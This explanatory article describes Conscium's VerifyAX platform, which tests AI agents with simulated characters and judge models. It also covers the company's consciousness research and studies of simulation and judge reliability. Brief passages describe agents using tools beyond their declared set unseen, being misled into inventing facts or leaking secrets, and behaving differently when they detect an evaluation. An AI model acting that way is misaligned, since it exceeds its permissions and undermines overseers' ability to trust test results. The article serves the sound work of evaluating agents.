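# Conscium's business of testing AI agents: VerifyAX, its customers and its link to consciousness research

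## What is Conscium, and why does it sell tests for AI agents?

Conscium is a British company that studies whether machines can be conscious and sells tests for AI agents. Daniel Hulme and four colleagues founded it in 2024. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as changing a record or approving a payment, as well as by writing text. Conscium's first commercial product, VerifyAX (now spelled Verifyax on its website), places an agent among simulated characters, scores how well it does its job and how it conducts itself, and can certify it for a particular role. VerifyAX does not test whether the agent is conscious, although Conscium hopes to do that one day. Most public information about the company comes from Conscium or its partners.

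### Founders and advisers

*Company Overview for CONSCIUM LTD*, from the UK's official register, Companies House, lists five directors who all took office on 10 January 2024: Hulme, Ed Charvet, Calum Chace, Ted Lappas and Panos Repoussis. Press coverage often credits Hulme alone with founding the company.

Hulme took a master's degree and a doctorate in AI at University College London and built up Satalia, an AI consultancy. The advertising group WPP bought Satalia in 2021, for $100 million according to Conscium's slides *The Future of AI Verification*, which predate the summer of 2025. Hulme became WPP's chief AI officer and still held that post in January 2026 (AI Magazine, 2026). Charvet had sold two businesses and then helped to run Logicalis, a large technology firm. Chace came from strategy consulting and writes books about the future of AI. Lappas, Conscium's chief technology officer,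 teaches at the Athens University of Economics and Business and jointly leads WPP's AI lab, which Repoussis, a specialist in optimisation, has also helped to lead. Three of the five founders have therefore had jobs at WPP, and Conscium lists WPP as a co-founder and shareholder.

The same slides list fourteen scientific advisers. They include Karl Friston, a neuroscientist known for the free energy principle, roughly the idea that living things survive by keeping what they sense close to what they predict. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, traces consciousness to feeling. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, doubts that today's kind of AI will become conscious. Megan Peters is a cognitive scientist, and others work on computer hardware modelled on the brain. The board is strong in the study of minds, but its members' reputations are weaker evidence about VerifyAX.

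### The research on machine consciousness

Conscium's original focus was consciousness. In November 2024 it claimed to be the world's first applied research organisation for AI consciousness, the technology news site UKTN (2024) reported in *Conscium founder*. On his website, Chace roughly defines consciousness as "the experience of experiencing". On this view, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being.

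Part of the motive is concern for the AI systems themselves. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) cite research suggesting that people may be able to build conscious AI now or soon. Such systems would arguably deserve moral consideration, and developers could create them in large numbers and cause them to suffer. Butlin and Lappas conclude that even an organisation with no interest in consciousness needs a policy on it, because it might create a conscious system by accident.

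They propose five principles. Organisations should prioritise understanding and assessing AI consciousness. They should build conscious AI only if it would do significant good and safeguards keep suffering to a minimum. They should proceed in stages, consulting experts as they go. They should share what they learn, but PRISM's *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* calls for withholding information that would help irresponsible people to create conscious systems and mistreat them. Finally, they should not make overconfident claims about their ability to understand or create conscious AI.

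Conscium published an open letter in support of these principles. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that more than 100 people had backed it by February 2025, including Anthony Finkelstein, a Conscium adviser, and the actor and writer Stephen Fry. Conscium also provided the first funding for PRISM, a non-profit that investigates sentient AI, according to Silicon Canals.

Hulme is also motivated by human safety. He used to think that superintelligence, AI that far outthinks people, was 40 years away, but he now assumes it will arrive within the decade. In his interview with AI Magazine, he asked whether people should build a conscious one on purpose. He argues that a machine that understands suffering might hold back from causing it, while a "zombie superintelligence" with no inner experience might not. The argument is speculative. People know what pain is and still hurt one another, so experience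 alone does not guarantee restraint. The argument is also in tension with the concern for the machines, since people could wrong a superintelligence that can feel pain. Under the second of the five principles, Hulme would need to show that the benefit was large and the suffering small before anyone built it.

The research has produced a book, *Perspectives on Machine Consciousness*, edited by Chace and Lappas (2026) and published by Taylor & Francis on 22 September 2026. Its 26 chapters cover what consciousness is, whether machines could have it, how anyone would know, and what would follow for law, policy and daily life. The contributors hold different positions. The book includes a chapter on the evidence for AI consciousness today, another called "The Mythology of Conscious AI", and a case against deploying AIs that merely seem conscious. The last chapter is a manifesto by Conscium.

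To mark publication, Conscium scheduled an online debate for 3 November 2026 between Solms and another of its advisers, the psychologist Nick Humphrey. Conscium's announcement, *Can We Make AIs Sentient*, describes their disagreement. Solms holds that feeling arises deep in the brainstem, and he is trying to build artificial agents that feel. His agents have needs that they must keep in balance to survive, much as an animal must regulate its temperature. Humphrey places felt experience in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and thinks it evolved late and only in social animals that needed a developed sense of self.

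### What Conscium sells

The founders planned a business alongside the research from early on. In its slides, Conscium calls understanding consciousness its mission and says it will build a "profitable business" on agent verification and neuromorphic computing. Neuromorphic systems copy the way brain cells signal, using bursts of activity called spikes instead of a steady flow of numbers. Hulme told AI Magazine that Conscium's neuromorphic work was already showing some gains in energy efficiency and adaptability.

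Of the two, only verification has reached customers. In October 2026 VerifyAX was the only product in the main menu of Conscium's website, with a price list, a user guide and a free trial. The menu also lists an Agentic Governance Assessment under resources, next to the blog and the open letter, so the assessment may be more a way to attract customers than a separate source of income. The name Neuroax appears at the foot of the page with the words "Coming Soon", but no public description of it has turned up.

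Conscium's partners have followed this shift towards testing, though not consistently. When Exponential-e, a British IT services company, announced in 2026 that it had appointed Hulme as an adviser, it described Conscium as a research organisation focused on machine consciousness. In a release of 6 March 2026 about the two companies' partnership, Exponential-e (2026) called Conscium an AI safety start-up.

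### Why a wrong action costs more than a wrong answer

A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it, but an agent can pay the wrong invoice or delete the wrong file before anyone checks. Enterprise AI World's *AI Governance in the Age of Agentic AI* says the risk shifts "from wrong answers to wrong actions". It measures that risk using two ideas from Singapore's guidance: the agent's action-space, meaning the tools and systems it can reach, and its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people oversee it. An agent that can move money carries much more risk, even under supervision, than an unsupervised one that can only read a calendar.

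Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents already approve transactions and run whole workflows inside companies. Their speed adds to the danger, because a faulty agent can repeat its mistake many times before a person notices.

A chatbot's false statements can also cost a company money. Slides from a March 2026 talk at the technology company Straive (2026) cite an Air Canada chatbot that invented a fare policy for bereaved travellers, for which the airline was held legally responsible. They also cite Zillow, a property company that bought houses at prices based on a model that overvalued them. Zillow wrote off $304 million and closed its home-buying division. Neither system was an agent in today's sense, but the larger loss came where a model's errors directly affected purchases.

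### What Conscium means by "verification"

In computer science, verifying a system means gaining assurance that it meets its specification, the written account of what it should do. Validation is a separate step that checks whether the specification describes what users need. An agent can pass verification and still be useless if its specification is wrong.

The strongest form of verification is formal proof. In model checking, the most common method for agents, software checks that a stated property holds in every state that a model of the system can reach. This suits an industrial controller with a limited set of states. An agent that runs on a large language model can receive any text, so nobody can list every case. According to Wikipedia's *Agent verification*, some questions about such agents are also undecidable, meaning no general procedure can answer them in every case. Engineers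 can avoid part of the problem by proving properties of a simpler component, such as a gatekeeper program that can veto the agent's actions.

Testing is less demanding but gives less assurance. The tester puts the agent in chosen situations and records what it does, so the results are direct evidence only about those situations. Certification is the tester's stated judgement, based on such tests, that the agent met the requirements for a particular role. Monitoring means checking for changes in the agent's behaviour once it is at work, for instance after a developer has replaced the underlying model.

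Conscium uses "verification" to mean testing in a simulation, and its certification and monitoring build on the results. Wikipedia also puts VerifyAX under simulation and notes that simulations do not give the mathematical certainty of a proof. Conscium sometimes uses stronger language, as when Charvet said in Exponential-e's partnership release that organisations need "certainty that agents will operate precisely as designed". Customers may well want that certainty, but tests alone cannot provide it. The value of the monitoring is also still under study. Computing & Business (2026), in *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents*, reported on 2 December that a government-backed pilot will examine whether monitoring can detect changes in agents once they are in use.

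### The commercial argument

Hulme made the case for the product at its launch in 2025, which Startups Magazine covered in *Conscium launches AI agent verification platform*. He said that agents can alter the real world, whereas generative AI can write a sonnet but cannot do this. Agents may soon manage a company's stock, match expense receipts to bank records or write personalised messages to thousands of customers. People supervise them for now, but he said they would soon work independently. By then, he argued, somebody must have shown that each agent performs as designed and does not stray from its task.

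The conclusion follows if supervision really does decline. Even then, it shows only that agents need testing, which a company could do itself instead of paying Conscium. But according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), no company can have a person approve every action and keep the productivity that justified the agent, and internal policies, committees and activity logs are not independent verification. An outside tester has less reason than the developer to overlook a fault.

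The launch announcement included a forecast of "many billions" of agents by the end of the decade, in a market that unnamed forecasters had put at trillions of dollars. WPP had built close to 30,000 agents, so it would take more than 33,000 organisations with as many agents as WPP to reach one billion.

Figures from 2026 show fast adoption, but none is a count of agents. The research firm Gartner, as cited by Exponential-e, predicted that 40% of business software applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025. This is also a forecast, and one application might contain a single agent or thousands. According to the Straive slides, 78% of companies use AI in at least one function, and 14% have company-wide governance and verification. The slides also report that people manually check the work of 74% of deployed agents, and that only 5% of agent outputs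 go straight to another system. These numbers are second-hand and deserve some caution. Implement Consulting Group's *Governing agentic AI* similarly finds that only about one in five business leaders report a company-wide plan for AI.

If the figure of 74% is roughly right, the unsupervised work that Hulme expected "soon" in 2025 was still the exception in early 2026, which weakens the claim of urgency. But companies still have a reason to buy tests, because checking agents' work costs money and they might do less of it if they trusted a test.

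### Testing conduct and testing for consciousness

Hulme's aims for Conscium go beyond this market. AI Magazine lists verifying AI agents, "including whether they are conscious", as one of the company's objectives, and separates that from its first product, which checks whether an agent is effective in its role. Conscium links the two more closely in the slides, which set out five levels of verification: knowledge and consistency (Level 1), tool use (Level 2), reasoning and planning in realistic situations (Level 3), "internal states" such as morality (Level 4), and consciousness (Level 5).

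Testing for consciousness is a different kind of problem from testing an agent's work, although the numbering makes it look like a harder version of the same exam. To show what VerifyAX tests, Computing & Business gives the example of an analyst's agent that has to supply a detail missing from its source documents. The agent should point out the gap rather than make something up, and anyone with the documents can check whether it did. Nobody has a comparable way to check for consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that none of the available tests can settle whether an AI is conscious, according to a 2026 digest, *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*. Another philosopher, Schwitzgebel (2026), devotes a chapter of *AI and Consciousness* to ten features that are only "possibly essential" to consciousness.

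Conscium's plan in the slides was to look for behavioural markers of consciousness. These are hard to interpret in a language model, which can talk convincingly about pain whether or not it feels any, because it learns from human writing full of descriptions of feeling. The relevance of a test also depends on how consciousness is defined. Hulme told AI Magazine that consciousness includes language and long-term planning as well as feeling and self-awareness, so a test of an agent's planning would cover one part of consciousness as he defines it. The same test would provide no evidence of consciousness under Chace's definition, which concerns only experience.

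Conscium's advisers also disagree on what a Level 5 test should look for. Solms would look for feeling that arises from an agent's efforts to keep itself going. Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that computation may not be enough to produce it. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on the present course, but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, an agent could pass any behavioural test Conscium devised without feeling anything.

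## How does VerifyAX test an agent, and what does it claim to check?

In a VerifyAX test, simulated characters talk to the agent being tested, and a separate AI model scores its replies. The fullest public account of the method is in Conscium's slides, which date from before the launch, so today's product may differ. Conscium's website now links to a Q&A page about the product's capabilities and to information for developers.

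Suppose the analyst described in Computing & Business is writing a briefing about a cargo ship and gives their agent three reports. The reports cover when the ship docked and what it carried, but not who bought the cargo. The analyst asks the agent for the buyer's name.

### Setting up the test

The customer first connects the subject agent to the platform. Conscium's slides mention A2A, a protocol that lets agents exchange messages; application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs call one another; and tools that use MCP, a standard way of linking AI models to outside software and data. The subject agent is a "black box", meaning the tester sees its inputs and outputs but not how it works inside. A customer should therefore be able to test an outside supplier's agent without access to its code.

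Somebody must then define the agent's role and what doing it well involves. The analyst's agent might be required to answer only from the reports, cite the passage behind each statement and say when the reports do not contain the answer. These choices matter as much as the test itself, because an agent that invented a name would pass if the only requirement were to answer every question.

In the slides, an AI agent or a human expert in the customer's field acts as the "Game Maker" and builds the scenario. The Game Maker picks characters from a library, gives each one some background and a goal, and decides what data and tools are available. It also sets the difficulty and prepares the correct answers. It then takes no part in the simulation.

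For a test of knowledge, the answer key is a bipartite graph, a network in which every link joins a question to a passage from the documents. Each question links to all the passages that a full answer should draw on. For example, "When did the ship dock?" might link to passages in two of the reports, while "Who bought the cargo?" links to nothing because no passage answers it.

### The conversation

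Each simulated character has its own personality, goals and memory, and a list of the people and resources it can reach. Conscium designed the characters so that they can communicate through text, audio, images or video. According to Computing & Business, the characters range from a helpful colleague to someone trying to mislead the agent.

In the ship example, a helpful colleague might ask for the buyer's name. A hurried manager might insist on a name within five minutes. A deceptive character might claim that another analyst has already confirmed the buyer and tell the agent to put the name in the briefing. The reports are the same each time, so the agent should still refuse to present any name as fact.

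The simplest test, at Level 1 of Conscium's five levels, needs only one character, an interrogator. The Game Maker gives the interrogator the questions but not the answers, so it cannot reveal them. The subject agent sees neither in advance. The interrogator asks the questions and records the whole exchange for scoring.

More complicated tests use a "Storyteller", an AI agent that changes the situation during the test. It can add or remove characters and tools, alter a character's goals, or introduce a surprise. At Level 1 it can also tell several characters to ask their questions at different times and in different styles. According to the slides, the Storyteller matters most at Level 3, where the agent being tested has to reason and plan in realistic situations.

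Halfway through the ship test, for instance, a Storyteller could deliver a fourth report that names the buyer. The agent should then give the name and cite the new report. This would catch an agent that had only learned to say "the reports do not establish this" whenever it was asked about a buyer.

Other companies also test agents with simulated people. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers simulated users that vary their wording and follow-up questions on each run. AWS says this exposes unusual cases that handwritten scripts miss. An improvising character can press an agent on a weak answer, as a real colleague would. But because each conversation is different, it is harder to compare two agents or two versions of one agent.

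### Scoring the replies

After the conversation, a judge model, which Conscium's slides call the Evaluator, scores the subject agent. The judge can read the characters' memories and the answer key, and it can interview the subject agent about what happened. The interview may help reviewers find a problem, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

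The slides list eleven measures for a Level 1 test. The most basic is coverage, the share of the relevant passages that the agent's answer includes:

coverage = relevant passages included in the answer ÷ all relevant passages

If a question links to four passages and the answer includes the content of three, coverage is 75%. The formula cannot score the question about the buyer, because that question has no relevant passages and the formula would divide by zero. A separate measure deals with unanswerable questions.

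Two other measures cover material that should not be in the answer. "Extra information" is anything from outside the passages that the question links to, even if it appears elsewhere in the documents. A "hallucination" is information that appears in none of the documents, so a true fact that the model picked up in training would count as one. That is reasonable for a briefing, where the analyst needs to trace every statement to a source, but it could be too strict for a general assistant.

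A good reply to the analyst would be "The reports do not name the buyer. The second report names the shipping agent, who may know." A bad reply would be "The buyer was Northgate Engineering," because none of the reports mentions that firm. The slides give no scores for a case like this, but the two replies would probably fare as follows on their measures.

| Measure | Reply that admits the gap | Reply that invents a buyer |
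|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | Good: states that the reports lack the answer | Poor: treats the question as answerable |
| Hallucination | Nothing to flag | Flagged: the name is in none of the reports |
| Citing sources | Can cite the second report for the shipping agent | Has no passage that supports the name |
| Extra information | Possible penalty for mentioning the shipping agent | Penalty for the name |

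The measures can conflict. The good reply may lose points for including the shipping agent's name, which is useful to the analyst but does not answer the question. The final score therefore depends on how much each measure counts. The slides give no weights, score scale or pass mark, and none have been found for the current product.

The test also needs questions the agent can answer. An agent that always said it didn't know would do well when asked for the buyer's name, but its coverage would be zero when the analyst asked for the docking date.

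The Evaluator puts its results into a report with scores and charts. According to the slides, customers also get a comparison with mainstream models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. This could help a buyer, because a specialised agent that does no better than a general model may not be worth its price.

### Tool calls and their effects

An agent can reply correctly and still do something it should not. In *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), the software company Red Hat describes a weather agent that politely declines a request unrelated to the weather. The record of its actions shows that it used tools outside its declared set before replying. Red Hat's test, AgentTrust, cuts an agent's overall trust score to zero for a single violation of this kind.

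The analyst's agent could fail in the same way. It might search a confidential database without permission, then correctly report that the buyer is unknown. A judge model that read only the conversation would give the agent full marks.

Public descriptions of VerifyAX do not make clear whether it would catch this. Computing & Business mentions only a review of the conversation. The Level 1 test in Conscium's slides relies on the interrogator's record and the optional interview, and neither would reliably reveal a hidden search. However, Level 2 concerns the use of tools, and the Evaluator has access to the data sources and tools inside the simulation, so VerifyAX may be able to check what an agent does with those tools. Checking the agent's use of its own tools would be harder, since the tester cannot see inside the agent.

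Some similar products are clearer on this point. LangWatch, which also tests agents with simulated users, says that its judge model reads both the conversation and the agent's internal actions. Anyone buying a test for an agent that moves money or changes records should ask Conscium for the same detail, because a transcript may not show those actions.

### Human review and the certificate

The judge model can make mistakes, so it matters that people can check its work. Computing & Business reports that reviewers can read the exchange and see which answer led to a poor score. In the ship example, a reviewer could search the three reports for "Northgate Engineering" and confirm within minutes that the agent had made it up. The reviewer could also see if the judge model had marked down the useful remark about the shipping agent.

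Conscium says VerifyAX can then certify the agent against the requirements of its role, or flag behaviour that needs attention. No sample certificate has been found, nor any rule on how long a certificate lasts. A certificate would need to identify the agent's version, its model and instructions, and the scenarios it faced for a buyer to tell whether the certificate applied to the agent on offer.

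### Competence

Conscium and its partners say VerifyAX checks three broad things. The first is whether an agent is competent at its job. When VerifyAX launched, Startups Magazine reported that the simulated characters would test an agent's "suitability to perform the role" its makers had designed it for.

The analyst's agent would pass if it gave the correct docking date, described the cargo without leaving out anything important, cited the right passages and said the buyer was unknown rather than inventing one. Competence is the easiest of the three claims to check when the tester has an answer key.

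Testing an agent is harder when the job has no single correct answer. The slides list tests of conflict resolution, emotional support and writing that suits a company's brand. Two sensible people could disagree about whether an attempt to calm an angry customer was any good. Scores on these tests depend much more on the judgement of whoever wrote the requirements, and on how the model applies them.

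### Reliability

Conscium's second claim is that VerifyAX checks whether an agent behaves the same way each time. Exponential-e, Conscium's IT partner, says the aim is to ensure that agents "operate consistently as intended".

Conscium's slides split reliability, in the broad sense, into several measures. Consistency is how stable an answer remains when a character repeats a question, and robustness is how stable it remains when the character rewords the question. The slides use the word "reliability" more narrowly, for errors in the format of answers, especially when the agent has a large store of documents to work with.

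The analyst's agent would pass only if it admitted the gap every time and never invented a name, whether the character asked "Who bought the cargo?" or "Which company was the customer?"

Repetition matters because an agent's answers can vary by chance. An agent that guesses one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test. If the runs are independent, ten of them have about a 65% chance of exposing at least one guess. Consistent answers can still be wrong, as they would be if an agent named Northgate Engineering every time.

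### Alignment

The third claim is that VerifyAX checks whether an agent keeps to its intended goals, as Hulme urged at the launch. Charvet has spoken of agents that stay within "defined parameters". An aligned agent, in this sense, does its assigned task and respects its limits.

Suppose one of the ship reports includes an informant's name, which the analyst has told the agent to keep secret. A character who claims to work in another department asks for the name. The agent passes if it withholds the name and carries on with the briefing, even if the character tries to persuade it to do something else. The slides include a measure of whether an agent leaks sensitive passages.

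Research on advanced AI uses "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a system's goals match what people want, including in situations where nobody can check its behaviour. An agent could follow its instructions throughout a test and still have goals that would lead it to act differently elsewhere. The narrow sense also leaves out whether the task is a good one, so a fraudster's agent that stuck to writing scam emails would count as aligned.

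Conscium's slides also propose tests of morality and bias, and describe a platform called Moral Me that gathers data on people's behaviour and values for use in alignment tests. One of the bias tests measures how far an agent's solutions favour equity over equality (roughly speaking, fair outcomes over identical treatment). People disagree about which is better, so a buyer would need to know which values such a test favours before relying on the result.

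Another bias test adapts a psychological method that uses people's reaction times to look for unconscious associations. An agent's response time can also depend on how busy its servers are, so a delay is weak evidence of bias. Tests like these are less convincing than a check on whether an agent revealed a secret.

### Repeat tests

Computing & Business reports that customers can repeat some VerifyAX tests after an agent changes. Its developer may rewrite its instructions or move it to a newer model while its job stays the same, and an update that improves its writing could also make it more likely to guess.

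Suppose the analyst's agent is asked the question about the buyer 20 times before an update and says every time that it doesn't know. Asked another 20 times after the update, it invents a name in six of its answers. The repeat test would show that the agent had begun to guess, even though an analyst might think it had improved because it still gets the docking date right and writes more smoothly.

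The transcripts could also help explain why. If all six failures came after the deceptive character claimed that a colleague had confirmed the name, the update probably made the agent easier to mislead. The developer could then tell the agent to trust only the reports and rerun the test.

For a fair comparison, the reports, characters, requirements and judge model need to stay the same. A new judge model might give different scores to identical replies. If the characters improvise, customers should also compare results over many runs, because one bad conversation might result more from an unusual question than from the update.

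### Monitoring an agent in use

Tests can be repeated before a new version of an agent is deployed, and monitoring follows deployment. Exponential-e says organisations can use the platform to evaluate agents "before and during deployment", but public descriptions do not explain how the monitoring works.

Conscium might rerun the simulated tests at intervals. This would help if a supplier updated the underlying model without telling the customer, and the correct answers would already be available. But it would miss problems that arose only in situations the tests didn't cover.

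Conscium could also examine the agent's real work. This would cover situations that nobody had thought to simulate, but it would require access to real documents, some of them confidential. There would also be no answer key, so if the agent named a buyer in a real briefing, the monitor would have to search the reports for that name. The monitor could instead track whether the agent admits less often that it lacks an answer. A drop might mean that the agent had begun to guess, or just that analysts were giving it better reports.

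## How much can a passed test tell a buyer?

Searches found no public evidence of how accurate VerifyAX is, such as error rates, a comparison of its judge model with human reviewers, or a case where one of its tests predicted a failure that later happened in use. Conscium's slides describe what each measure is meant to detect but not how often it is wrong. According to the slides, Conscium expected to verify WPP's knowledge-base agents by the end of June 2025, but no results from that work have turned up.

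The first outside check may come from the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), the UK government's venture fund for national security and defence. According to Computing & Business, NSSIF is backing a pilot that will examine how useful VerifyAX's assessments are before an agent goes into use. No results had appeared by 2 December 2026.

For now, the best guide is research from 2026 on simulated users and judge models in general. None of these studies tested VerifyAX.

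*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) shows why testing with simulated users is attractive. Maiorano tested a live chat agent with simulated users who each had a goal. Some asked which option had the highest score and then told the agent to apply it. In 23% of these two-step tasks, the agent answered the question correctly but failed to carry out the action, for instance by pointing the user to a settings panel. A test of single questions would have passed the first answer and missed the problem. After about two weeks of fixes, the pass rate in the simulated conversations rose from roughly 57% to 70%.

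### How many clean conversations are enough?

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its conversations. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

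p ≈ 3/n

A buyer who sees 300 clean conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Twenty clean conversations, as in the earlier ship's cargo example, rule out only failure rates above about 14%. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the job. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month could fail in 100 of them and still be within that bound. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

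The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent, and simulated ones may not be. Three hundred conversations might consist of ten scenarios, each run 30 times with the same documents and the same model playing the characters. If an agent always does equally well or badly within a scenario, the buyer really has ten observations, and the upper bound is about 26%. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for less extreme cases:

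effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 30 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 conversations provide as much information as about 44 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of about 7%.

The other assumption is that the tests represent real work. The bound applies only to the kinds of conversation that the test-builder chose, and a real analyst may ask something different. Reusing the same test makes this problem worse. If a developer fixes every failure in a set of 300 conversations and then reruns the set, a clean result partly reflects the developer's knowledge of the test. Some of the improvement that Maiorano measured could have the same cause.

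A small sample is at least cheap to enlarge. A full run of Maiorano's simulated users cost $0.17, so 300 conversations would cost at most $51 at that rate, though VerifyAX may cost more. A tester could also use many different scenarios, base them on a random sample of real requests and keep some hidden from the developer. Deliberately difficult tests can make the result a cautious estimate of the agent's performance, if they include the difficulties that arise in real work.

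### When the judge model is wrong

Even a large test depends on the judge model detecting failures. Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 1,000 conversations, and the judge catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good conversations.

| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good conversations | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

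The judge flags 65 conversations, but only 16 are real failures. It would report a failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Most of the flags are false because good conversations greatly outnumber bad ones, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces many false alarms.

If the tester knows both of the judge's error rates, it can correct the total:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

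Here, that is (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 2%. No public figures for VerifyAX's judge have turned up, so a buyer cannot make this correction.

A single figure for how often the judge agrees with people is not enough either. *Trusting your judges*, a guide from the makers of the Drupal website software, warns that a judge that passes everything can look highly accurate. In the example above, such a judge would assess 98% of the conversations correctly but catch no failures, while the more useful judge in the table would assess only 94.7% correctly.

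Measured error rates vary widely. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026) reports that a judge running on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, disagreed with database evidence in 668 of 1,237 checks. That is 54%, slightly worse than a coin toss if each verdict was yes or no. The figure appears to come from one of the newsletter's listed sources, a Red Hat Developers article of 2 December 2026 about testing agents for malicious tool calls. The newsletter does not separate missed failures from false alarms.

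Maiorano cites a more encouraging earlier benchmark study, in which GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. That study measured agreement about the quality of answers, which a judge can assess from the text, unlike a hidden change to a database. VerifyAX's judge also has an answer key for its knowledge tests, which should make grading easier.

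A judge model can also give the same verdict twice and be wrong both times, as the title of *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) suggests. The paper evaluated judge models for agreement, consistency and bias.

The best reply to these objections is that VerifyAX lets people read the conversations. Checking the 65 flagged conversations would remove the 49 false alarms and take much less work than reading all 1,000, but it would not find the four failures that the judge passed. A random sample of 100 passed conversations would probably miss them too, so the tester should also plant known failures and count how many the judge catches.

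### Simulated people and real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared people with simulated customers on 165 airline and retail tasks from a standard test of customer service agents. The test normally uses a simulated customer, but the researchers had 451 people talk to the agent instead. They then compared these conversations with ones in which 31 AI models played the customer with the same agent.

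The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, showed little uncertainty and tended to adjust without complaint when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to object. This made the tasks easier, and the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. On a scale of 0 to 100 for similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

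The models also overrated the conversations. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, so this problem may not disappear as AI improves. But the human participants were paid volunteers following written instructions, and real customers with their own money at stake might behave differently.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent while changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so it could pass or fail a test with a 70% pass mark depending on which model played the customer.

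They also compared simulated customers with people in the United States and found errors in both directions. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. On the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. Chance may explain part of the second gap, because an agent with a 10% success rate would fail five times in a row more than half the time.

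The test was least informative about the customers the agent served worst. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human results was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the success rates are out of date.

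VerifyAX's characters may be harder to please than these customers, since some of them try to mislead the agent. But a hostile character can still behave unlike any real person. A tester could check how realistic the characters are by having a few dozen people go through the same scenarios and comparing their results with the simulated ones. Simulations are also more useful for comparing two versions of an agent than for predicting how often either will fail, because both versions face the same unrealistic characters.

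Agents may also behave differently if they notice they are being tested. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, sorts the agents partly by whether they suspect an evaluation or recognise that their world is simulated. Statements that count as recognition include "This is a constructed simulation" and a remark about how slowly time passes between the agent's actions.

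An agent that suspects a test might be more careful than it would be at work. Conscium's design removes one clue because, according to the slides, agents do not know about the clock that starts and ends the simulation. Odd dialogue or a suspiciously small set of documents could still reveal the test. VerifyAX treats the agent as a black box, so it would not detect a suspicion that appeared only in the agent's private reasoning. Testers could compare the agent's behavior in simulations with its behavior on similar real tasks.

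### A pilot in four regulated industries

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, June 2026) reports a pilot of simulation-based certification in financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare, using rules from the United States and Vietnam. The pilot mainly compared ways of writing test scenarios to find which covers the most rules and catches the most faults.

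An AI model wrote the scenarios under four conditions. In the simplest, it received only the agent's role and industry. In another, it combined five personas with six types of situation, an approach similar to that of a commercial product from Lyzr. The other two used an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. One supplied eight extracts as plain text, and the other supplied the structured version with 30% of the rules held back.

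The four methods produced 1,800 scenarios in total. Tuan and Sanyal compared them with a checklist of 125 legal requirements. They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, such as a wrong financial threshold, and counted how many the tests exposed.

| How the model wrote the tests | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| Personas and situations | 33% | 53% |
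| Extracts from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| Structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

On average, every method left more than half of the requirements untested and missed at least 43% of the planted faults. The structured ontology clearly covered more requirements than the personas, and this result held when two other AI models wrote the scenarios. The ontology's lead over the other two methods could be due to chance, as could the differences in faults caught. No agent reached the 95% pass rate that the proposed scheme requires for approval, although Tuan and Sanyal call that threshold illustrative.

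The study has serious weaknesses. Tuan founded the company behind the platform and designed both the ontology and the checklist for measuring its coverage. One AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the main set of scenarios and judged all the results, and no human experts checked its judgements. The finding that the ontology caught the fewest faults is easier to trust, because it goes against the founder's interest.

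Tuan and Sanyal also describe a simulation that found a fault in a real agent. A Vietnamese bank was trying out an agent that screened new customers for money laundering, but did not let it make decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulation then flagged a faulty rule that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. This is one example from the platform's developers, but it shows how a test can find a fault that most ordinary cases would not reveal.

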